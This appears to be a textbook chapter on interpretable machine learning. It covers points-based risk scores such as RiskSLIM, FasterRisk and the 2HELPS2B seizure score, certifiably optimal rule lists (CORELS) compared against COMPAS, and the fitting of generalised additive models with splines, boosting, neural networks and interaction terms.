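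A model whose probabilities match the observed frequencies is well calibrated. Among people whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, measure calibration error as the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed frequency at each score. They compared several ways of producing scores with at most five features and points from −5 to 5. In the table, the first figure is the AUC and the second is the calibration error, both averaged over five test folds:

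| Method | Re-arrest of 22,530 released prisoners | Income above $50,000, 32,561 people | Response to 41,188 marketing calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the weights | 0.555, 7.3% | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.574, 2.6% |
| Multiply, then round | 0.692, 24.2% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.700, 11.2% |
| One point per feature | 0.698, 21.8% | 0.814, 25.4% | 0.715, 6.2% |
| RiskSLIM | 0.699, 2.4% | 0.854, 2.6% | 0.760, 1.3% |

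RiskSLIM is Ustun and Rudin's own method. The row above it is Burgess's method from 1928, with points allowed to be negative. On the re-arrest data, this older method ranks prisoners almost exactly as well as RiskSLIM, as Vold's early comparison of parole scores would suggest. Its poor calibration comes largely from treating the points as log-odds. Burgess instead used a table of the observed violation rate for each range of scores.

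Ustun and Rudin tested a correction that refits the conversion from score to probability. It improved calibration, but it could not bring back features that rounding had removed, and some groups with higher predicted risk still had lower observed risk.

The marketing data also show why calibration alone is not enough. When Ustun and Rudin rounded the weights of the final model, every feature's weight became zero and everyone got a probability of 11.9%. The true rate was 11.3%, so the calibration error was only 0.6%, but the AUC was 0.5 and the score was useless.

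### Searching over whole numbers directly

RiskSLIM avoids rounding altogether by searching only among models that are already valid scores. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ · (number of features with nonzero points)

where the points for each feature are whole numbers from −5 to 5. Here sᵢ is the total score of case i, including the baseline, and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the same logistic loss as before, with the score as the log-odds, and C₀ does the work of λ. Because one unit of loss is not one unit of misclassification, a value that suits rule lists won't necessarily suit C₀.

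With 48 features, as in the re-arrest data, about 170 billion candidate scores use exactly five of them, not counting the choice of baseline. RiskSLIM handles this many candidates with *cutting planes*. The solver replaces the logistic loss, which is a curved surface, with a set of flat planes that touch it from below, because the planes are much easier to minimise over. Each time the solver reaches a promising set of whole-number points, it calculates the true loss there and adds another plane, which makes the approximation more accurate near that set.

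The planes never rise above the true loss, so their lowest value is a limit that no score can beat. The *optimality gap* is the difference between this limit and the loss of the best score found so far, as a percentage of that score's total loss. A gap of zero proves that no better score of the permitted form exists for the training data. In the comparison above, RiskSLIM had 20 minutes for each model. The gap reached zero on two of the six data sets, fell below 4% on two more, and was still 9.7% on the income data and 27.8% on a set of spam emails. Features with continuous values slow RiskSLIM down, and so do strongly correlated features, because they make many different scores almost equally good.

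An exact solver is not always necessary. Ustun and Rudin also rounded the coefficients of 1,100 penalised models, adjusted the points one at a time to lower the loss, and kept the best result. On the income data, this method matched RiskSLIM's AUC of 0.854, with a calibration error of 3.1%.

The exact method was more useful when a hospital added detailed requirements to a seizure score, such as no more than four features and no more than two cut-offs for any one brain-wave pattern. RiskSLIM found a score that met these requirements and had an AUC of 0.801. The best alternative reached about 0.75, and finding and testing it took 33,000 model fits, compared with six for RiskSLIM. Because RiskSLIM's optimality gap was zero, the analysts could also tell the doctors that any remaining loss of accuracy on the training data came from the requirements.

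### How FasterRisk saves time

FasterRisk does not prove that its scores are optimal, but it usually finishes within minutes. It starts with the beam search described above, which produces a good sparse model with decimal weights. Next, it swaps one feature at a time for another and keeps the models whose loss is at most 30% higher than the first model's. Finally, it turns each model into a points score by trying about 20 multipliers.

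FasterRisk keeps the multiplier m in the model and calculates the probability from the score divided by m. In the example with three weights of 0.4, a multiplier of 5 gives 2 points per feature and a baseline of −5. A person with all three features scores 1. Dividing by 5 gives 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55, the same as before rounding. The table that converts scores to risks already includes this division, so the user doesn't have to do it.

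When the multiplied weights are not whole numbers, FasterRisk rounds them one at a time, each time choosing the weight to round, and whether to round it up or down, by what seems to harm the fit least given the rounding so far. Suppose two features nearly always occur together and each has a weight of 1.4. Rounding both to 1 takes 0.8 from their combined effect of 2.8, but rounding one to 1 and the other to 2 adds only 0.2.

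Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per model. It ran out of time on the COMPAS data for any score with more than two features, and on a credit data set for any with more than one. FasterRisk also had higher test AUCs on the data sets they used. Part of this advantage comes not from a better search but from the multiplier, which lets FasterRisk choose from many more scores than RiskSLIM can. FasterRisk can bound the loss that rounding adds, but it can't show that it chose the best features.

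The swapping step gives the user a choice between different scores that predict about equally well, a small-scale example of Breiman's Rashomon effect. On breast biopsy data, FasterRisk produced one score that counted an oval shape as evidence against cancer, and another that ignored oval shapes and added a point for being 45 or older. Their test AUCs were 0.853 and 0.859, so a radiologist could reasonably pick whichever made more medical sense.

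### A seizure score, from points to probability

Doctors already use one score that RiskSLIM produced. Some critically ill patients have seizures that nobody can see, so hospitals monitor them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, fitted a score to 5,427 recordings from three hospitals. About one in eight included a seizure. The score is called 2HELPS2B, after its six items:

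| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Any of three patterns: lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity, or bilateral independent periodic discharges | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern | 1 |

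A patient with an earlier seizure (1), sporadic discharges (1) and brief rhythmic discharges (2) scores 4. The published risks are those of a logistic model with a baseline of −3, so the log-odds are 4 − 3 = 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Every further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The doctor needs only the top two rows of this table:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
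|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |
| Observed in the data | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% | 92% |

The predicted risks match the observed rates well but not perfectly. Among patients with 2 points, 34% had seizures (95% confidence interval 31% to 37%), so the predicted 27% is too low by more than chance would explain. With whole-number points and no multiplier, the steps between risks are fixed, so one group's predicted risk can't be adjusted separately to fit better. A hospital could print the observed rates instead, after checking them on its own patients.

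Struck and colleagues report a cross-validated AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7% for the short score. A logistic regression with no limit on the number of variables and no requirement for whole-number coefficients used 21 variables and reached 0.837 and 2.0%. The short score's AUC is only 0.018 lower, and a doctor can add up the score at the bedside. Neurologists have since recommended one hour of monitoring for a score of 0, 12 hours for 1, and at least 24 hours for 2 or more.

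All the original recordings lasted more than six hours, and the authors advised caution with shorter ones. Hospitals have used the score more widely anyway. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 670 routine EEGs from one unit. Doctors had ordered more than three quarters of these because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness. Patients chosen this way may have a different seizure risk at each score, so the published risk percentages need rechecking even if the points still rank patients well.

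### Rules and trees: greedy splitting

CART and similar procedures build a tree greedily. They try every possible first question, keep the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeat the process within each branch. They never test whether a different first question would have led to a better tree.

Suppose that a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, and that all four combinations of valve positions are equally common. Half of the machines fail whether the first valve is open or shut, and the same is true of the second valve. Splitting on either valve first therefore doesn't improve the predictions, so a greedy procedure starts with some other feature that happens to be slightly correlated with failure in the sample. It may then need many more splits to correct for that first choice. A tree with three splits, all on the valves, would make no mistakes.

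Real data are seldom this awkward, and greedy trees are often good. But when one performs poorly, the builder can't tell whether small trees don't suit the problem or the greedy procedure missed a good one.

### Proving that a short rule list is the best

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that finds the rule list with the lowest value of error plus λ times length and proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower one. The proof covers only the training data, so the builder still has to test the list on other cases.

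CORELS starts from a set of candidate conditions such as "male and aged 18 to 20". The Broward County data that ProPublica collected on COMPAS yielded about 122 of them. Since order matters in a rule list, there are about 25 billion ways to arrange five of these conditions, and far more for longer lists. CORELS builds lists from the top down and uses several bounds to rule out most of the possible lists without evaluating them.

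The main bound works because the first matching rule decides each case. Later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes, so adding rules to an unfinished list can never reduce its errors. Suppose λ = 0.01 and the best complete list so far has a total of 0.37. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 36% of all cases, its total will be at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38. CORELS can then discard every list that begins with those two rules, which may be millions. Even if they misclassify only 34.5%, for a total of 0.365, a third rule would bring the total to at least 0.375, so no list that adds rules to those two is worth trying.

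Other bounds also follow from λ. A rule that applies to less than a fraction λ of the cases can't correct enough errors to offset the penalty for adding it. With 6,000 training cases and λ = 0.005, every rule must apply to at least 30 cases. CORELS also compares unfinished lists that contain the same conditions in different orders. These lists all leave the same cases for later rules, so CORELS keeps only the most accurate one. For five conditions, that removes 119 of the 120 possible orders.

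The data also put a lower limit on any model's error. If 100 people have identical features and 40 of them were re-arrested, any model will be wrong about at least 40 of them. Angelino and colleagues found that without this bound, the search on the Broward data took more than 180 times as long and ran out of memory before finishing. On a set of police stops in New York, the bound from comparing orders was the most important.

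The run time depends heavily on λ, as the New York data show:

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to prove it is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

CORELS found the best list early and spent most of its time ruling out the others. A builder who stops it before it finishes will therefore often have the best list already, but no proof that it is the best.

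Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) uses bounds in the same way to search for the best small tree. Searching for trees is harder than searching for lists because each branch can split again, so there are many more trees than lists of a given depth. Billa and colleagues describe GOSDT's trees as smaller than greedy ones and still competitive in accuracy. GOSDT works only with yes-or-no features, so the builder must first divide features such as age or income at chosen cut-offs, and each extra cut-off enlarges the search.

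Optimal search still takes longer in 2026. In tests on 216 data sets, Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to make models sparse took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". One compromise for trees is to search exhaustively over the first few questions, where a bad choice does the most harm, and choose the later ones greedily.

### The comparison with COMPAS

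Angelino and colleagues used the Broward data to test whether courts need a proprietary model to predict re-offending. The data cover people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014, and the outcome is a new criminal charge within two years. They fitted CORELS to 6,907 complete records with λ = 0.005. In most of the ten folds, it found almost the same three rules as the recidivism list given earlier, which cover very young men, people in their early twenties with two or three priors, and anyone with more than three priors. The only difference was that the second rule covered ages 21 and 22 instead of 21 to 23.

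The CORELS lists classified 66.5% of the people in the test folds correctly, and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points from fold to fold, so this gap is too small to show that either is more accurate. Logistic regression, random forests and six other methods did not differ significantly from CORELS either. Even a list of two rules, which used only age and priors, did about as well. Angelino and colleagues mention that Dressel and Farid (2018) later got a similar result from logistic regression on age and prior convictions.

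Angelino and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what value COMPAS has. The evidence supports them for Broward County and this outcome, but two features of the comparison favour the rule lists. CORELS was trained on Broward records, while COMPAS was developed elsewhere, so a fairer test would apply both to a county that neither was developed on. The comparison also turns COMPAS's 1-to-10 score into a yes or no by counting every score of 5 or more as a prediction of re-offending. This discards the difference between a 5 and a 10, which a judge can see and which AUC would have taken into account.

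Both points are only a limited defense of COMPAS. Any county with enough records can fit its own rule list, so the buyer can get the advantage of local fitting. A seller who believes that the full scale is more informative could publish a test of it.

The two models tie, but neither is good, because each is wrong for one person in three. More flexible methods did no better, so the recorded features, rather than the form of the model, probably limit accuracy.

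The rule lists are also relevant to the dispute over whether COMPAS is racially biased. ProPublica called it biased because it wrongly labelled black defendants who did not re-offend as risky more often than white ones, and more often missed white defendants who did re-offend. The CORELS lists show nearly the same pattern, although they use only age, sex and priors. When Angelino and colleagues offered race to CORELS as a feature, none of the best lists used it. They point out that black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on average, 4.4 against 2.6.

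Unequal error rates are therefore poor evidence that COMPAS uses race as an input. They may still be evidence of unfairness, because the number of recorded offences depends partly on whom the police arrest. Angelino and colleagues say it is unclear whether their lists are fair, and argue only that people can debate a transparent model more easily. A critic of the rule list can object to a particular line, such as the one that counts more than three priors against a person of any age.

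### Choosing a form and noticing when it fails

A rule list suits problems where a few conditions matter a great deal and the user must make a yes-or-no decision, but it is poor at adding up weak evidence. The recidivism list gives the same prediction for a man of 24 with three priors and a woman of 60 with none. A points score would give them different totals, and its user can decide later how high a score calls for action. If a computer will do the arithmetic, a sparse linear model with decimal weights is usually better, because it avoids rounding and can use age or blood pressure without cut-offs.

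People can use any of these models carelessly, even though the models are short. Angelino and colleagues note that people have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with only nine factors, in serious criminal cases.

The builder should compare the models from different folds before relying on one. At λ = 0.005, the recidivism lists hardly changed between folds, but Angelino and colleagues found that lists became less stable as λ fell and the lists grew. If the features change from fold to fold while the accuracy stays the same, the data support several models about equally well. The predictions may be fine, but the builder shouldn't treat the chosen features as the ones that matter. A larger λ may help, or an expert can choose from a pool of good models.

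Rare outcomes cause a different failure. In the larger New York data set, officers found a weapon in only 3.3% of 325,800 searches, so a model that always predicts "no weapon" is wrong only 3.3% of the time. A rule that predicts a weapon reduces the error only if more than half of the people it selects are carrying one. To justify its penalty at λ = 0.01, the rule would have to remove nearly a third of all the errors. Minimizing the objective without adjustment would therefore tend to produce an empty list.

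Angelino and colleagues resampled the training data to offset the imbalance. Their lists then selected well under 25% of the stops, which included at least 40% of the weapons. But if the resampled data contain equal numbers of both outcomes, "yes" means only that the risk is above the 3.3% average, and an officer would be badly wrong to read it as "probably armed". Points scores work better for rare outcomes because the logistic loss rewards a model for raising a probability from 3% to 10%, even though both probabilities give the same yes-or-no prediction.

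Long run times often come from how the builder prepared the features. Removing near-duplicate features, using fewer cut-offs or increasing λ can shorten a search considerably. If the solver still doesn't finish, the optimality gap shows how much the solution could improve at most. When the gap is small, another day of computing is rarely justified.

Using fewer cut-offs also makes the model cruder. In the second breast biopsy score, a woman gets 1 point at 45 and 3 more at 60, so the contribution of age jumps from 0 to 1 and then to 4. More cut-offs would make the steps smaller and more like a curve. Liu and colleagues point out that a linear model with enough cut-offs is a generalised additive model.

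## Fitting a generalised additive model

The fitting procedure for a generalised additive model (GAM) estimates each feature's curve from the data, so the model's builder doesn't have to choose cut-offs by hand. It has to fit all the curves together, because features are usually correlated and the best curve for one depends on the others.

### The formula

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give the general form as

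g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with features x₁ to xₙ, each f is the shape function of one feature, and β₀ is the baseline. The *link function* g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. For a quantity such as a house price, g usually leaves E[y] unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability p, and g converts p to its log-odds. If every shape function is a straight line, the formula becomes the linear or logistic regression described earlier.

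The formula doesn't determine the height of each curve. For example, adding 1 to the age curve and subtracting 1 from the income curve leaves every prediction unchanged. Fitting procedures therefore centre each curve by shifting it until its average over the training cases is zero, and add the difference to β₀. A positive value on a centred curve means the feature raises the score above the baseline. An analyst can also delete a centred curve without changing the average score, as Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Additive Models*.

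### Four groups of patients

To see what an additive model can and can't capture, suppose that patients stay in hospital after an operation for 1 day if they have neither diabetes nor a wound infection, 3 days if they have only diabetes, 2 days if only an infection, and 8 days if both. The four groups are equally large, so the average stay is 3.5 days.

Patients with diabetes stay 5.5 days on average and the others 1.5 days. The "curve" for diabetes therefore has just two points, +2 and −2. Patients with an infection stay 5 days on average and the others 2 days, which gives +1.5 and −1.5.

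| Patient | Actual stay | Additive prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 3.5 − 2 − 1.5 = 0 | +1 |
| Diabetes only | 3 | 3.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 4 | −1 |
| Infection only | 2 | 3.5 − 2 + 1.5 = 3 | −1 |
| Both | 8 | 3.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 7 | +1 |

The residual is the actual stay minus the prediction. The model is wrong by one day for every group, and no other additive model has a smaller average squared error.

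The variance of the stays is the average squared distance from the mean, (2.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 4.5²)/4 = 7.25. The average squared residual is 1, so the additive model explains 6.25 of the 7.25 units of variance, or 86%. Diabetes accounts for 2² = 4 of those 6.25 units and infection for 1.5² = 2.25.

A different link function can leave less of the variance unexplained. Diabetes alone multiplies the stay by 3 and infection alone by 2, so multiplying these effects gives a prediction of 6 days for patients with both, which is not far from the actual 8. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and an additive model explains 99% of the variance in the logarithms of the four stays.

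### Splines and backfitting

The classical way to fit a GAM uses *splines*, which are smooth curves made by joining short polynomial pieces. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, describe a version that minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ · Σⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply a curve bends, and it is zero for a straight line. A large λ therefore forces the curves to be nearly straight, while a small λ lets them follow the data closely. Software can choose λ by a form of cross-validation. Lou and colleagues used this kind of fit on data about the strength of concrete and got a nearly straight line for the amount of cement, but clearly bent curves for the amount of water and the age of the concrete.

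*Backfitting* is a way to find several curves at once. It starts with every curve at zero and fits the first to the outcomes minus the baseline. It then fits the second to the residuals from the first, and so on. After the last feature, it returns to the first, discards the old curve and fits a new one to the outcomes minus all the other curves. It continues through the features in this way until the curves no longer change.

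One pass is enough for the hospital example, because the four groups are equal. But suppose that the two conditions usually occur together, so that of every ten patients, four have neither, four have both, one has only diabetes and one has only an infection. The average stay is now 4.1 days. Patients with diabetes stay 7 days on average and the others 1.2, so the first pass gives diabetes ±2.9. That figure includes part of the effect of infections, and later passes correct it:

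| Pass | Diabetes | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.90 | ±0.96 |
| 2 | ±2.32 | ±1.31 |
| 3 | ±2.12 | ±1.43 |
| Final | ±2.00 | ±1.50 |

After one pass, diabetes seems to matter three times as much as an infection. By the end of the fitting, the ratio is 4 to 3, the same as when the groups were equal.

Yes-or-no outcomes need an extra step, because nobody can observe a patient's log-odds. *Local scoring* replaces each outcome with an artificial target, the current log-odds plus (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), where y is 1 or 0 and p is the predicted probability. For a patient with a predicted probability of 0.2, the log-odds are −1.39, and the target is 3.61 if the event happened and −2.64 if it didn't. If the event happens to 20% of such patients, their targets average −1.39 and the curves don't move. If it happens to more of them, the average is higher and the curves rise. The procedure runs backfitting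 on these targets, giving each case a weight of p(1 − p), then recalculates the targets and repeats.

Splines fit jumps poorly. If doctors start treating patients differently at age 65, the true risk may jump there, but a spline spreads the change over several years on either side. Reducing λ makes the curve steeper at 65 but also lets it fit noise at other ages.

### Boosting with small trees

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from thousands of small corrections. It is part of InterpretML, a free software package. In its basic form, the procedure has five steps:

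1. Divide the range of each numerical feature into bins, set all the curves to zero and set the baseline to the average outcome.
2. Take one feature and fit a tree with two or three endpoints to the current residuals, using only that feature.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's output, typically between 1% and 4%, to that feature's curve.
4. Recalculate the residuals and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, start again with the first.
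5. Stop when the error on a held-out part of the data no longer improves.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the curves add up to log-odds, and the residual is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.

A tree with two endpoints adds a single step to the curve. Agarwal and colleagues write that accurate GAMs of this kind can need millions of trees, too many to read one by one. But the trees for each feature add up to one number per bin. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, each curve then works as a lookup table, and making a prediction only requires looking up one value per term and adding them up.

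Because the fraction in step 3 is small, the order of the features doesn't matter much. Where diabetes and infections usually occur together, the first step of backfitting gave diabetes ±2.9. Boosting with a fraction of 4% gives diabetes ±0.116 and then infection ±0.105, so fitting diabetes first makes little difference. Later rounds move diabetes towards ±2 and infection towards ±1.5.

Since February 2024, the default settings have not strictly followed this rotation. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* describes extra "greedy" steps, which go to the features where they help most, and warns that the curves may differ from those of older versions. The program also starts with rounds that place cuts at random. According to InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs*, these rounds establish a smooth basic shape, and the program then looks for the best cuts to fit any sharp changes that remain.

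Trees fit jumps well, because a single cut at 65 reproduces an abrupt change there. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a method for finding biological hypotheses in nucleotide sequences, uses EBMs and treats a step in a curve as a possible threshold. But trees also fit a gradual trend as a series of steps, some of which may be due to chance.

*Bagging* helps to identify those steps. The program fits the whole model several times, 14 by default, on different random parts of the training data. It averages the resulting curves to get the final one and uses their spread to draw error bars. Caruana and colleagues used 100 fits and drew error bars extending one standard deviation on either side of the average. They preferred these to the narrower standard error of the average because bagging is known to underestimate how much complex models vary.

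In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026), Fang, Tan and colleagues object that error bars of this kind take a lot of computing and have only a heuristic justification. Their method keeps a running average of the trees instead of a sum, and the average settles at a known fraction of the right answer. With a learning rate of 1, for example, the diabetes curve would settle at ±1, because the residuals would still contain an effect of ±1 and each new tree would repeat the current curve. Doubling the curve gives the correct ±2. Because the average settles predictably, Fang and colleagues can derive confidence intervals for each curve, and calculating them takes no longer when there are more cases.

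The proof for these intervals assumes that the true relationship is additive and that no true curve is steeper than some fixed limit. The intervals therefore don't allow for errors from a missing interaction, and they aren't guaranteed to hold where a true curve jumps.

### One neural network per feature

A neural additive model replaces each curve with a small neural network that takes a single feature as input. The model adds the networks' outputs to the baseline, and training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error of the sum. The weights inside each network are as opaque as any other network's, but a reader doesn't need to interpret them, because a graph of the network's output against its one feature shows exactly what the network contributes.

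Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks have trouble fitting jumps. They tested this on artificial data with 100 evenly spaced inputs, each with its own random probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A network with 1,024 hidden units was large enough to fit every jump, but it still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data.

Their remedy is a hidden unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of by w. Raising w from 3 to 4 then increases the slope from about 20 to about 55, so a small change during training can make the curve much steeper. Networks of these units fit the artificial data far better, but they overfit easily and need strong regularisation. On intensive care records, they produced more jagged curves than ordinary networks but had about the same AUC, so the AUC could not show which jumps were real.

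To show uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues train several models and plot all their curves on one graph, with shading to show how much data there is in each region. Where the curves separate, the data don't determine their shape well.

The main reason to use networks is that they combine easily with other networks. Agarwal and colleagues trained a neural additive model on data from more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients to estimate how much each patient would benefit from several treatments. They trained it jointly with a second model, which used its outputs as parameters to predict mortality. Networks also handle outcomes with several classes easily. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes a scheme in which all the classes share one set of curves and each class has its own weights for them.

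### Adding interactions

The residuals in the hospital example have a pattern. They are +1 when a patient has both conditions or neither, and −1 when the patient has just one. A term that depends on both features can capture this:

| | No infection | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | +1 | −1 |
| Diabetes | −1 | +1 |

With this term, every prediction is exact, and the three terms account for 4 + 2.25 + 1 = 7.25 units of variance. Features with many values need a larger grid, which software draws as a heat map with a colour for each value. The formula becomes

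g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum includes only selected pairs. Selection is necessary because the number of pairs grows quickly. There are 1,035 possible pairs of 46 features, and Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of them in a model of pneumonia risk.

The usual procedure comes from *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* by Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013). It fits the one-feature curves first and holds them fixed. It then ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each could remove, keeps the top k, and fits a surface to the residuals for each pair. k can be chosen by cross-validation.

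The ranking test, FAST, is deliberately crude. It cuts the range of each feature in the pair once, which divides the cases into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. It tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the best result. The hospital example has only one possible combination, which gives averages of +1, −1, −1 and +1 and reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0. Stored running totals let the program evaluate each combination without going through the data again.

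Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 artificial cases with 11 true interactions. It ranked ten of them above all the false pairs, but ranked the eleventh, which involved a weak feature, below a false one. FAST took about ten seconds, while a more accurate method took almost a week. But FAST needs plenty of data. In another test, with 100 features and therefore 4,950 pairs, it needed about a million cases to rank the pairs reasonably well.

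Correlated features can put false pairs on the list, because an interaction with one feature looks much like an interaction with a near-copy of it. When Lou and colleagues made two features correlate at 0.95, a false pair got onto the list, but its weight fell quickly during fitting because the model also contained the true pair. They define a term's weight as the standard deviation of its contributions. The weights are 2 for diabetes, 1.5 for infection and 1 for the interaction. A builder can sort the finished terms by weight and remove the smallest.

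### When the curves are flat

An additive model cannot capture the earlier example of a machine that fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, a pattern logicians call *exclusive-or*. Neither valve affects the failure rate on its own, so both curves are flat at zero. With failure coded as 1 and non-failure as 0, the model predicts 0.5 for every machine and explains none of the variance. Changing the link function does not help, but adding a single interaction term of ±0.5 makes every prediction correct.

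Somebody who saw only the two flat curves would conclude that the valves don't matter. GAMI-Net, a neural method, can make the same mistake because it tests a pair of features only if at least one of them already has a curve in the model. FAST tests every pair.

The pattern also affects how the surface is fitted, because after the first stage no single cut on either feature reduces the error. An ordinary greedy tree would therefore choose its first cut almost at random. Lou and colleagues instead try every cut on one feature, pairing each with the best cuts on the other feature, chosen separately above and below it.

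Exact cancellation like this is rare in real data, but part of an effect can cancel. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) simulated an outcome that followed a rising straight line plus a wave as one feature increased. A second feature inverted the wave in half of the cases. A neural additive model fitted a nearly straight line to the first feature because the upright and inverted waves averaged out.

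Pairwise terms can also miss effects that depend on three features together. If a machine failed whenever an odd number of its three valves were open, knowing the positions of any two would not improve the prediction, so a model with every pair would still learn nothing.

### The builder's choices

The number of bins limits how fine the curves can be. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives defaults of up to 1,024 bins for a single feature and 64 per feature for a pair, so one heat map can have up to 4,096 cells. By default, the bins hold roughly equal numbers of cases, so they are narrow where data are plentiful. Fewer bins are better for ranking pairs. Lou and colleagues got the best results with about eight, because a larger number picked up chance patterns and a smaller number missed some real interactions.

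With splines, λ controls smoothness. In an EBM, the builder can change how many early rounds use random cuts. The default is 75 for yes-or-no outcomes and 500 for quantities. InterpretML's documentation recommends trees with two leaves (endpoints) for features with gradual effects and three for features with many sharp changes. By default, InterpretML also handles missing values separately from the rest, which can cause overfitting if only a few values are missing.

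Builders sometimes know which way a curve should go. For example, a lender may require that predicted risk never rises with income. An EBM can enforce this during fitting, but InterpretML's documentation advises against this because boosting may then reproduce the forbidden pattern through a correlated feature, such as savings, where the builder is unlikely to notice it. The builder can instead fit the model without the constraint, then replace the income curve with the closest one that never rises. This changes only the income curve, so a builder who needs the rule to hold for every applicant must also leave out all interactions that involve income.

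The number of interactions affects how much there is to read more than any other setting. By default, InterpretML now includes three interactions per feature for yes-or-no outcomes and five for quantities, whereas an earlier default was 0.9. With 46 features, three per feature means 138 heat maps, which few people would look through. InterpretML's guide advises choosing the number for readability, perhaps by including more than necessary and then dropping the least important. Accuracy alone is a poor basis for the choice because, for quantities, it tends to keep improving up to 25 or even 50 interactions per feature.

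Builders can also limit the curves. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (Shankar and Cohen, 2026) automates this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better models in a population. For each feature, the algorithm decides whether to drop it, use a straight line or use a spline, looking for models with both low error and low complexity. In all five runs on Californian house price data, the most accurate model it found had a lower error than a standard GAM with a spline for every feature. The models chosen to balance error and complexity had a third or less of the standard GAM's complexity score, but were more accurate than it in only two runs. That score is mostly the width of the confidence intervals, so it measures how precisely the curves are estimated more than how much a person has to read.

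*BAM* (2026) limits the shapes of the terms rather than their number. It gives every curve and surface a compact formula, on the grounds that free-form shapes can be hard to interpret.

### Models that are additive within regions

Even a few heat maps make the model harder to read. In the hospital example, the −1 for a patient with only diabetes belongs to diabetes and infection jointly, so diabetes no longer has a single contribution to the prediction. To see how one feature affects the outcome, a reader has to combine its curve with every heat map in which it appears.

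*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which can give a feature more than one curve. Simple conditions on the other features determine which curve applies. The hospital data need two curves for diabetes, one for patients without an infection (±1) and one for patients with an infection (±3):

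| Patient | Baseline | Diabetes | Infection | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Diabetes only | 3.5 | +1 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Infection only | 3.5 | −3 | +1.5 | 2 |
| Both | 3.5 | +3 | +1.5 | 8 |

All four predictions are exact, and each feature has one contribution per patient. In a CALM fitted to bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

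The infection column shows only part of an infection's effect. It rises by 3 days when a patient gets an infection, but the infection also switches the patient to the other diabetes curve. This switch adds 2 days for a patient with diabetes, for a total of 5, and subtracts 2 days for a patient without it, for a total of 1. CALM plots mark such switches with a dotted line and an arrow that shows whether the switch raises the prediction, lowers it, or can do either. A feature that controls many other curves will have many of these lines.

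Fitting a CALM starts with an accurate opaque model, which is used only to find the interactions. For each feature whose effect in that model varies a good deal from case to case, the procedure grows a small tree of conditions on the other features to separate cases where the effect differs. It keeps a tree only if that tree adds enough to what the others capture. This removes duplicates, since the hospital interaction could be represented equally well by giving diabetes two curves and infection one, or the reverse. Boosting then fits all the curves to the original data. The CALM can't include an interaction that the opaque model didn't capture.

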